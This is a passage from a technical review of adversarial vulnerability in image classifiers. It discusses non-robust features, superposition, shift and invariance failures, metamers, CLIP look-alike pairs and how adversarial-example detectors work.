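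The proportion of likely bugs depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. The table gives the share of successful standard attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10 and are therefore likely bugs. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| Largest change per pixel value | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Likely bugs, ordinary training | Likely bugs, sharpness-aware training |
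|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, most successful attacks are likely bugs, because so small a change rarely alters a predictive pattern. At 8/255, the standard attack nearly always alters one. Crawford and colleagues suggest that training shapes the loss around predictive patterns, so the gradient points toward them whenever the perturbation can be large enough to alter them. An adversarially trained network shows the same shift, but only at much larger perturbation sizes. Likely bugs made up 36.6% of successful attacks on it at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

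The table covers only the adversarial examples that one attack finds. Nakkiran's attack also used changes of up to 8/255, and for nearly every image it found examples that seldom transfer. Bugs are therefore still plentiful at that size, even though the standard attack almost never finds them.

Sharpness-aware training provides the best evidence that the two mechanisms are separate. It greatly reduced the share of likely bugs at small sizes, but the average L2 change needed to alter predictive patterns was 0.38, the same as for ordinary training. Adversarial training raised this distance to 1.61. A developer can therefore remove many bugs without making the network's features more robust. Crawford and colleagues still expect a continuous range of cases between bugs and feature-based examples, so any cutoff such as 0.10 is partly arbitrary. The score would also be less informative for networks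 whose behavior varies a lot between training runs.

### Whether non-robust features are real features

A pattern that predicts labels might still be a shortcut that says little about what is in the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, propose that a real feature should help under several methods of learning, including methods that use no labels. They built CIFAR-10 training images that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. On these images they trained further networks in four ways:

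- predicting labels
- recognizing altered copies of the same picture
- filling in hidden parts of a picture
- removing noise from a picture

They then placed a linear classifier on top of each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with unaltered images.

In the worst of the four cases, robust features kept 79.1% of the original accuracy and non-robust features kept 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning. They compare these features to backdoors, meaningless patterns that someone plants in training images so that a network associates them with a label.

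The results limit the feature view less than the title suggests. To a person, an image in the non-robust set resembles a random picture from another class, with the useful pattern contained in slight changes. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out that pattern from the much stronger visible content, so it is unsurprising that the network fails to do so. The patterns also predict the labels of the original test photographs, where nobody planted them. Whether that makes them "real" depends on what one wants from a feature, but they only need to help predict labels to explain why networks trained with labels are easy to fool.

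Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of things people see. For example, a network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, which reliably accompanies the shape of a dog but which a small change can disguise. If so, the pattern looks like noise when an attacker adds it on its own, even though it is part of how a dog looks. The alternative is that non-robust features are accidents of the data set, unrelated to the visible object.

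To test this, they trained networks on relabeled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the networks should have learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's activations. In these images, only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

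With random targets, the networks classified about 21% to 23% of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh measured. With fixed targets, leakage cannot raise accuracy, which was only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. On nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%, accuracy was 22% to 24%. So at least some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones, but the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak.

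Entanglement may also explain why researchers have had trouble removing non-robust features from data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a training set from the activations of a robust network and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network classified 42.2% of test images correctly under changes of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. But at 8/255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

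Most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 exploited features, so bugs cannot account for the gap. Crawford and colleagues infer that the visible patterns in the rebuilt images contain smaller, fragile patterns, and that ordinary training relearns the fragile ones. So whether a pattern is robust depends partly on how a network processes it, which editing the training images cannot fully control.

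### Why attacks transfer between networks

The feature view can explain transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had observed between networks trained on separate halves of the data. If both networks learn the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that alters those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They attacked a ResNet-50 to make perturbed images with fixed wrong labels, trained each design on those images, and measured its accuracy on the original test set. The designs that scored highest were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and a new network learns almost nothing from them.

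How well an attack transfers between networks depends on how they were trained as well as on the data. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. This suggests that networks share fragile patterns less widely than would be expected if only the data mattered.

The most fragile patterns also transfer less well than slightly more robust ones. Springer and colleagues attacked networks with various amounts of adversarial training and tested the resulting images on ordinary networks of other designs. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never transferred from an ordinary network, but they transferred much more often from a network trained to resist very small changes, with an L2 length of about 1/16. Many networks seem to share the slightly more robust patterns,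 while the most fragile ones differ from network to network.

### Superposition

The feature view describes patterns in data, but does not explain how a network represents them or why a small change to the input has such a large effect on its activations. Some researchers look for the explanation in superposition, which occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature changes the values the network computes for others. This interference usually does little harm because only a few features are active for any one input.

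*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a small task. In the simplest version, each input has seven numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one with the largest number. The network must compress the seven numbers into two dimensions before classifying the input.

Suppose the network represents the classes by seven arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. It multiplies each arrow by its class's input number, adds the results to get one point in the plane, and scores each class by how far the point lies along that class's arrow. An input of 1 for some class adds 1 to that class's score and 0.62 to the scores of its two neighbors. It lowers the scores of the classes two steps away by 0.22 and those three steps away by 0.90.

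Now take an input with 1 for class 1 and 0 for the rest. Class 1 scores 1 and class 2 scores 0.62, so the network is right. An attacker raises the numbers for classes 3 and 4 from 0 to 0.3. The correct answer is still class 1, but the scores become

$$\begin{aligned}
s_1 &= 1 - 0.3\times 0.22 - 0.3\times 0.90 \approx 0.66,\\
s_2 &= 0.62 + 0.3\times 0.62 - 0.3\times 0.22 \approx 0.74.
\end{aligned}$$

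The network outputs class 2, although the input still contains no evidence for that class. With seven dimensions and perpendicular arrows, the same change would have affected neither score.

### Experiments on superposition and robustness

In networks like this one, Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective attack from the arrangement of the arrows. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the formula for the attack does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The networks were linear, and a gradient search on a linear network should find the best direction whether or not the features overlap.

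Their experiments with different amounts of superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct class. Robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew while the number of dimensions stayed fixed.

Stevinson and colleagues also propose that attacks transfer between networks when correlations in the data force the networks to store features in similar ways. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for neighboring classes tended to be active together, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

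For image classifiers, the evidence is strongest in the least typical networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between the output layer's class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class.

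The network with 2 dimensions classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with 10. Correlations covered a similar range in networks without a narrow layer. The correlation was 0.14 with low weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and 0.79 with the highest setting, which reduced the activations to about 6 effective dimensions. Overlap between the class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a network with more dimensions than it needs, though features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other.

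Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active, since networks store more features when each one is rarely active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

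Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in such networks. They compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. But this measure is indirect, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that other differences between the networks could affect it.

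The number of active features is also ambiguous evidence. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attackers activate many interfering features at once. But a weaker, single-step attack left the average almost unchanged at 128.

### Whether superposition competes with the feature view

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space and so reduces superposition. Elimadi tested this in the same kind of small network, using 30 strong features to represent robust features and 70 weak ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while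 ordinary networks dropped none at two of those settings.

However, the design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, which never exceeded 0.2, while the attack could change the input by a total of about 1. A network under such an attack gains almost nothing by storing the weak features. The network also had to reconstruct its input, not predict labels, so "non-robust" here means weak and easily overwhelmed. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates classification. The result makes the proposed chain of causes plausible, but nobody has yet traced it in an image classifier.

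Superposition mostly complements the feature view. On the feature view, networks learn fragile patterns because those patterns are useful for prediction. The superposition account describes how storing many patterns together makes a network easier to disturb. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as "complementing rather than replacing" existing ones, and claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

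The two accounts do conflict over what makes a feature fragile. In the feature view, a pattern is fragile because a small change to the image can erase or reverse it, so any network that relies on it is vulnerable. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabeling experiment. In their account, a perturbation may activate the network's useful frog features through interference, without containing a pattern found in real frogs. A new network could still learn from the perturbation if its own features interfere similarly.

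If superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, a network large enough to store every feature without overlap should resist small perturbations after ordinary training. Such a network should still be easy to fool if fragile patterns in the data are enough to cause adversarial examples.

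## Failures without an attacker: when image distance and feature distance disagree

A small perturbation fools a network by moving an image a long way in feature space, and harmless changes can have the same effect. A network can also make the opposite mistake and give nearly the same features to pictures of different things. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) treats these as complementary sources of error. Whether a pair of images involves either one depends on whether the images share a true label and how close their features are.

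| | Near features | Far features |
|---|---|---|
| **Same true label** | Correct: two similar photographs of a dog, both labeled "dog" | Sensitivity failure: a photograph of a dog and a slightly shifted copy, which the network labels "cat" |
| **Different true labels** | Invariance failure: an O and a Q, both labeled "O" | Correct: a dog and a truck, each with its own label |

No fixed threshold separates near from far. In most experiments, researchers count features as far apart when the network's label changes, although a tiny change in the features can change the label if two classes had almost equal scores.

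### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

If black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shift sideways by one pixel, every pixel in the picture switches between black and white. In a picture the size of CIFAR-10's, the L2 distance between the two versions is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, the largest possible, yet a person sees the same stripes. By contrast, a short stroke turns an O into a Q, and if the stroke covers eight pixels of a grayscale picture, the L2 distance is at most $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$.

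*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changed the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible.

They also show that choosing a better distance measure is not an easy fix. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the closest labeled example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

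### One-pixel shifts

A very slight turn of the camera shifts a photograph by a pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this changes a network's answer. They made two versions of each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. One procedure cropped a square from the photograph and then moved the crop one pixel diagonally. Another shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Of two variants, one filled the background with blended colors, and the other enlarged the picture by a pixel instead of moving it. People could not perceive the difference in any of the four procedures.

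Depending on the network, the answer changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs with the cut-out squares and for 11% to 29% with the black background. If a photograph has one correct label, at least one of two different answers must be wrong. Near-ties between classes do not fully account for the changes, because the probability of the network's first choice moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average. These are ordinary errors, since Azulay and Weiss used a fixed shift and did not search for a harmful one.

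The result is surprising because convolution is supposed to make a network insensitive to position. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so when the image shifts, the layer's responses shift with it. Many networks then sum each feature's responses over all positions, so the total should not change.

This argument fails when a network downsamples, keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one, to save computation. Suppose a detector responds only when an eye is exactly at the center of its window. If the network keeps only the responses at even positions, shifting an eye one pixel to the side from an even position removes its contribution to the total. The effect multiplies over several layers. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, keeps one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave its totals unchanged.

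The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding positions. Blurring spreads each response over its neighbors, so the positions that remain can preserve the total. However, a network also applies nonlinear functions, which can undo this benefit. Azulay and Weiss give a worked example, and the table below shows a smaller one of the same kind. A single response lies at one of two neighboring positions. The blur replaces each value with twice itself plus its two neighbors, and the nonlinear step sets values of 1 or less to zero.

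| Step | First signal | Shifted signal | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Every second value kept | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Small values set to zero | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 0 |

Networks with added blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time when the picture on the black background was much smaller than the objects in training. On CIFAR-10, a small network without downsampling was completely unaffected by shifts and about as accurate as one with downsampling. This design needs too much computation for larger images.

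### Invariance that does not generalize

Training could in principle make up for the design, because developers train networks on randomly positioned crops of each photograph. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained this way do learn to ignore shifts, but mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. ImageNet photographs follow strong patterns of composition. Almost all the Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in centered close-ups of the face.

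To test the effect of these habits, Azulay and Weiss compared each test photograph's features with those of the ten most similar training photographs. For the most typical photographs, the chance that a one-pixel shift changed the network's answer was close to zero. For the least typical, it approached 30%, even though all the test photographs were cropped the same way as the training photographs. Sensitivity to shifts is therefore partly a generalization failure, since the network has learned to ignore position only in familiar kinds of pictures.

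The effect of rotation also depends on content in newer systems. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated letters and handwritten characters and compared their features with those of the originals. The features became less similar at larger angles in CLIP, SigLIP (a later model of the same type) and DINOv2 (which learns from images without text).

They also asked models that accept both images and text whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of pairs of photographs but only 75.6% of pairs of characters from 50 scripts, where guessing gives 50%. The two tests used different rotation angles, which may explain some of the gap, but GPT-5.2 was also less accurate on sketches (92.3%), which were rotated by the same angles as the photographs.

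### Neighboring video frames, compression and noise

Video provides small, natural changes between frames. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos, together with up to ten frames on either side. Four annotators removed frames with a wrong label or a noticeable change in the object's position, the background or the blur, leaving a median of 20 similar frames per video.

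A network's score on each video was based on its worst answer among these frames. Across 45 classifiers, this scoring lowered accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. The best network's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first collection and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second.

The scoring method accounts for part of the drop, since counting the worst of 20 frames gives a network 20 chances to err. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study with a less strict measure, in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Picking the worst frame is a small search, much like an attacker's, although nobody altered the frames.

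Compression could also have caused the errors, because the worst frame might be the one that compression had damaged most. Shankar and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on images with added noise, blur, contrast changes or JPEG compression. These networks still lost a median of about 16 points on each collection. Adversarial training also helped little. The ImageNet network most robust to pixel attacks at the time lost about 3 points less than other networks of similar accuracy. This is unsurprising, because pixel distance is a poor measure of visible change. A slight movement alters pixel values along every edge in the picture, often by far more than the attacks used in training do.

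Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, show that features can move far without losing the information a classifier needs. They trained a linear classifier on features from DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, to sort photographs into ten classes. It correctly classified only 71% of randomly rotated photographs and 58% of noisy ones. They then inserted a small trained network between DINO and the classifier, leaving DINO unchanged. Accuracy rose to 94% on rotated photographs and 86% on noisy ones, so DINO's features must still have contained most of the relevant information.

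This approach cannot repair an exact invariance failure, because if two images have identical features, every later stage receives the same input for both and must produce the same output.

### How training discards information

Every classifier has to discard some information to give two different photographs of a dog the same label. But ordinary training penalizes discarding information only if doing so makes the training images' labels harder to predict.

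Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $z_s$ be the network's class scores and $z_n$ the rest of the information in the image $x$, which the network does not use for classification. The information that the image contains about its label $y$ then splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

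Training increases the first part. Once the scores determine the labels of the training images, the second part is zero on those images, even if $z_n$ contains much evidence about the label. That evidence is redundant as long as it agrees with the scores, so training does not push the network to use it. If the pattern behind the scores is later missing or misleading, the network has not learned to use the evidence in $z_n$ instead.

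To make the unused information visible, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backward. It has as many outputs as inputs, and the outputs determine the image exactly. A few outputs serve as class scores, and the rest have no effect on the classification. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly lower than a ResNet-18's.

They then took the scores $z_s$ from one image and the ignored outputs $\tilde z_n$ from another, and ran the network $F$ backward:

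$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

The new image looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first, including all 1,000 class probabilities on ImageNet. An approximate version of the attack also worked on a ResNet-152, which cannot be inverted. These images show how little of a picture's visible content the scores depend on, but because they are constructed, we can't tell from them how often a network makes such mistakes on photographs.

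### Shortcuts, backgrounds and textures

Shortcut learning means relying on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but that people would not use to define the class. Jacobsen and colleagues added two shortcuts to images of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image indicated the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture.

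A ResNet made no errors on the training images in either version. When the telltale pixel was missing at test time, its error rate was 73.8%, although the images were otherwise almost unchanged. When the textures no longer matched the digits, its error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The digits were as legible as before, but the network had evidently learned little about their shapes.

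Jacobsen and colleagues also changed the training objective to penalize any information about the label in the ignored outputs. This reduced their reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel version and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture version.

Networks seem to make similar mistakes on real photographs, such as classifying a dragonfly as a banana. But a single photograph is weak evidence about what a network relies on, because nobody has varied the object and its surroundings separately. The digit experiments do this, but their shortcuts are more reliable than any likely to occur by accident in photographs.

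### Metamers

Metamers are physically different inputs that produce matching responses in a system. The term comes from research on human vision, where two different mixtures of light can look like the same color. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at a chosen layer, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations.

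They did this for ten image networks and asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. People recognized many of the metamers from early layers. For metamers from the last layers, people's accuracy was close to chance, although the networks still classified them as reliably as natural images. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to recognize spoken words.

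Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. An image that people cannot assign to any class has no true label, so strictly speaking these metamers are not invariance failures. They are closer to the static that Salvatore and colleagues got a network to classify confidently as "cat".

Metamers that people found hard to recognize were also hard for networks other than the one they were made from. Each network therefore seems to discard information in its own way, beyond what the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) supports this with metamers that match the activations of several convolutional networks at once. These metamers were recognizable even when made from late layers, while late-layer metamers from single networks were not. The method did not work for groups of ordinary vision transformers,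 so a shared task alone does not guarantee that networks keep the same recognizable content.

Sensitivity and excessive invariance can also change independently. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its metamers easier for people to recognize without making the network more robust.

### CLIP's look-alike pairs

Invariance failures also occur in images that nobody made to cause them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two existing image collections for visibly different pairs to which CLIP gives nearly the same features, keeping those with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. People then examined the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. Humans answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the models tested in late 2023 answered both questions about a pair correctly less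 often than random guessing would.

A related test uses 135 pairs of pictures, divided equally among nine kinds of visual difference. A model passes on a pair if it matches both pictures to the right descriptions.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| EVA02 | 5.0 billion | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.9 billion | 82.0% | 37.8% |
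| DFN | 1.0 billion | 83.4% | 39.3% |

Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds of difference, color and the state of an object. The original CLIP's low score is partly a result of selection, as with ImageNet-A. *un2CLIP* (2025) describes the pairs as collected adversarially against that model. The other models' scores are better evidence of a general weakness, because nobody chose the pairs to fool them.

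*un2CLIP* and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) later reported that further training improves these scores substantially. A more direct remedy is to train CLIP's features to resemble those of DINOv2, since the pairs were chosen so that DINOv2 separates them. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that doing this with three versions of CLIP raised the scores by only 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points, or three to four pairs out of 135. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the results for single categories, because each contains only 15 pairs.

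Whether these pairs count as failures depends on the task. A dog facing left and a dog facing right have the same ImageNet label, so a classifier should give them similar features. That similarity is a failure when a system built on CLIP has to identify which way the dog is facing. Captions seldom mention such details, which probably explains why CLIP's training preserves so little of them. The features in a pair still differ slightly, so a later stage could in principle amplify the difference.

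### When robustness goes too far

Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial training is harmful if some of the allowed changes alter the true label. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people give to image $x$. The smallest change that turns $x$ into a recognizable member of another class has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : o(x+\Delta) \neq o(x)\}.$$

If a developer enforces the same answer out to a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the network will misclassify the image where the true label first changes. With a smaller radius, the network can still be oversensitive to harmless changes at larger pixel distances. The goldfinch photograph illustrates the dilemma, because a network that ignores all changes of length 19 will also ignore the pineapple.

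Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. A program altered 100 digits to resemble the closest digits of other classes, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. At least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

They then tested a network proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic examples, but it agreed with the human judges on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original labels remain correct, which is false for many of these digits.

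Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test digits are clean and include few borderline cases. A network can do well on them by using patterns that are too robust, the counterpart of non-robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this collection, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not easily disturb it.

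The problem is probably milder for most CIFAR-10 defenses, because the usual limit on changes is 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite changes of 25/255 that reliably fool people and 32/255 that can blend one class into another. But even digit networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network.

Adversarial training has some benefits for invariance, but they depend on which stage of the network is examined. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one stage of a network while leaving a class score nearly unchanged. When they maximized the difference in pixels, the images found for an adversarially trained network were more recognizable than those found for an ordinary one. When they maximized it in deeper layers, the adversarially trained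 network's images became harder to recognize and the ordinary network's became easier, so the advantage shrank.

### Whether geometry reveals an attack

Sensitivity and invariance failures can be two descriptions of the same error. Take a handwritten 3 on the background texture that accompanied 7s in training, which the network labels "7". Call this image $x^*$, and let $x_1$ be an ordinary training 3 and $x_2$ a training 7. If $D$ is the network's label, then

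$$\begin{aligned}
D(x^*) &\neq D(x_1), & o(x^*) &= o(x_1),\\
D(x^*) &= D(x_2), & o(x^*) &\neq o(x_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The image is a sensitivity failure when compared with the 3 and an invariance failure when compared with the 7. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the two failures differ mainly in the choice of reference image. The classification therefore applies to a pair of images, whereas a network in use receives only one.

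Image and feature distances also don't indicate whether anyone searched for the error. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a crop by one pixel within a slightly larger photograph, as a small turn of the camera would. They counted how often a random shift changed the network's label and how often an attacker could change it by choosing the worst shift. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and AFC is a network designed to be unaffected by shifts that wrap pixels from one side of the image to the other.

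| Network | Label changes under a random shift | Label changes under the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% |

A shift chosen by an attacker is about two and a half to three times as likely to change the label as a random shift, but the attacker is still choosing among slightly shifted photographs that a camera could have produced by chance.

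The features were even less stable than the labels. In DINOv2's feature space, each photograph has a nearest neighbor among 1,300 other pictures of the same class. A random shift changed that neighbor for 15% of the photographs, and the worst shift changed it for 38%. This measure may exaggerate how far the features moved, because many pictures of one class can be almost equally close to a photograph.

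Pixel attacks still differ from natural shifts, which usually change some pixels much more. But a deployed network normally receives only the attacked copy, so it cannot measure the change.

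## How detectors work and what they assume about the attacker

Without the original for comparison, most detectors reduce an image to a score and flag it when the score crosses a threshold.

The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections. If 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 95 attacked images and 495 clean ones. Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

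*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, divides detectors into supervised ones, which learn from attacked images, and unsupervised ones, which learn only from clean images. It also distinguishes between attackers who know nothing about the detector, those who know its type and build an approximation of it, and those who know it completely.

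### Classifiers trained on known attacks

The most direct way to detect attacks is to train a network to classify inputs as clean or attacked. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network of this kind to one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the classifier as usual, froze its weights and made an attacked copy of every training image. They then trained the small network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images to output the probability that an image had been attacked.

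The alterations were invisible to people, but for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector correctly labeled more than 80% of test images as clean or attacked. Guessing would give 50%.

Detectors varied in how well they caught attacks they weren't trained on. On ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on a single-step gradient attack was 89% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on a version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest class boundary. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool was 81% to 91% accurate on each of the five attacks tested. Detectors generally transferred best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

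One detector stayed at 50% on the attack it was trained on, while a detector trained on a stronger version of that attack reached 78% on the same images. The weaker attack had therefore left a detectable pattern that the first detector had not learned.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that detection works because each attack algorithm selects among many possible perturbations in a consistent way. The design therefore assumes that future attackers will use similar algorithms. It also assumes that they will ignore the detector. When the attack was changed to mislead both the detector and the classifier, the detector's accuracy fell close to 50% at some settings, while the classifier still misclassified more than 70% of the images. Training the detector against such attacks kept its accuracy above 70%.

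### Distance and density in feature space

Other detectors measure how unusual an image's features are. The Mahalanobis distance does this by comparing the features $z$ with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of clean images, either for one class or for all of them:

$$M(z)^2 = (z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

When the features are uncorrelated, this is the squared deviation of each feature divided by its variance, summed over the features.

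Suppose that a class has two uncorrelated features with mean $(0,0)$ and variances 1 and 4. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of the class's images have a squared distance below 5.99, so a developer who accepts a false positive rate of 5% sets the threshold there. For images with features $(2,2)$ and $(3,0)$, the squared distances are

$$\frac{2^2}{1}+\frac{2^2}{4}=5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3^2}{1}+\frac{0^2}{4}=9.$$

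The detector accepts the image at $(2,2)$ and flags the one at $(3,0)$, regardless of who produced them. An honest user's photograph of an unusual dog could have features $(3,0)$, and an attacker could alter an image so that its features are $(2,2)$. An image at $(0,4)$ is farther from the mean in a straight line than one at $(3,0)$, but it would also pass, with a score of 4, because the class varies more along the second feature.

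Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, use this distance and three other scores. One is the average distance to the $k$ nearest clean images in a reference batch, and another is an estimate of how densely clean images fill the surrounding region. The third, local intrinsic dimensionality, uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the nearest clean images and the largest of them, $r_{\max}$:

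$$\text{LID} = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\left(r_{\max}/r_j\right)}.$$

If the neighbors lie at widely varying distances, the average logarithm might be 0.5, which gives a dimension of 2. If they are all almost equally distant, the average might be 0.05, which gives a dimension of 20. Points in high-dimensional regions tend to have neighbors at nearly equal distances, so a high dimension suggests that the image has left the thin region where clean features lie.

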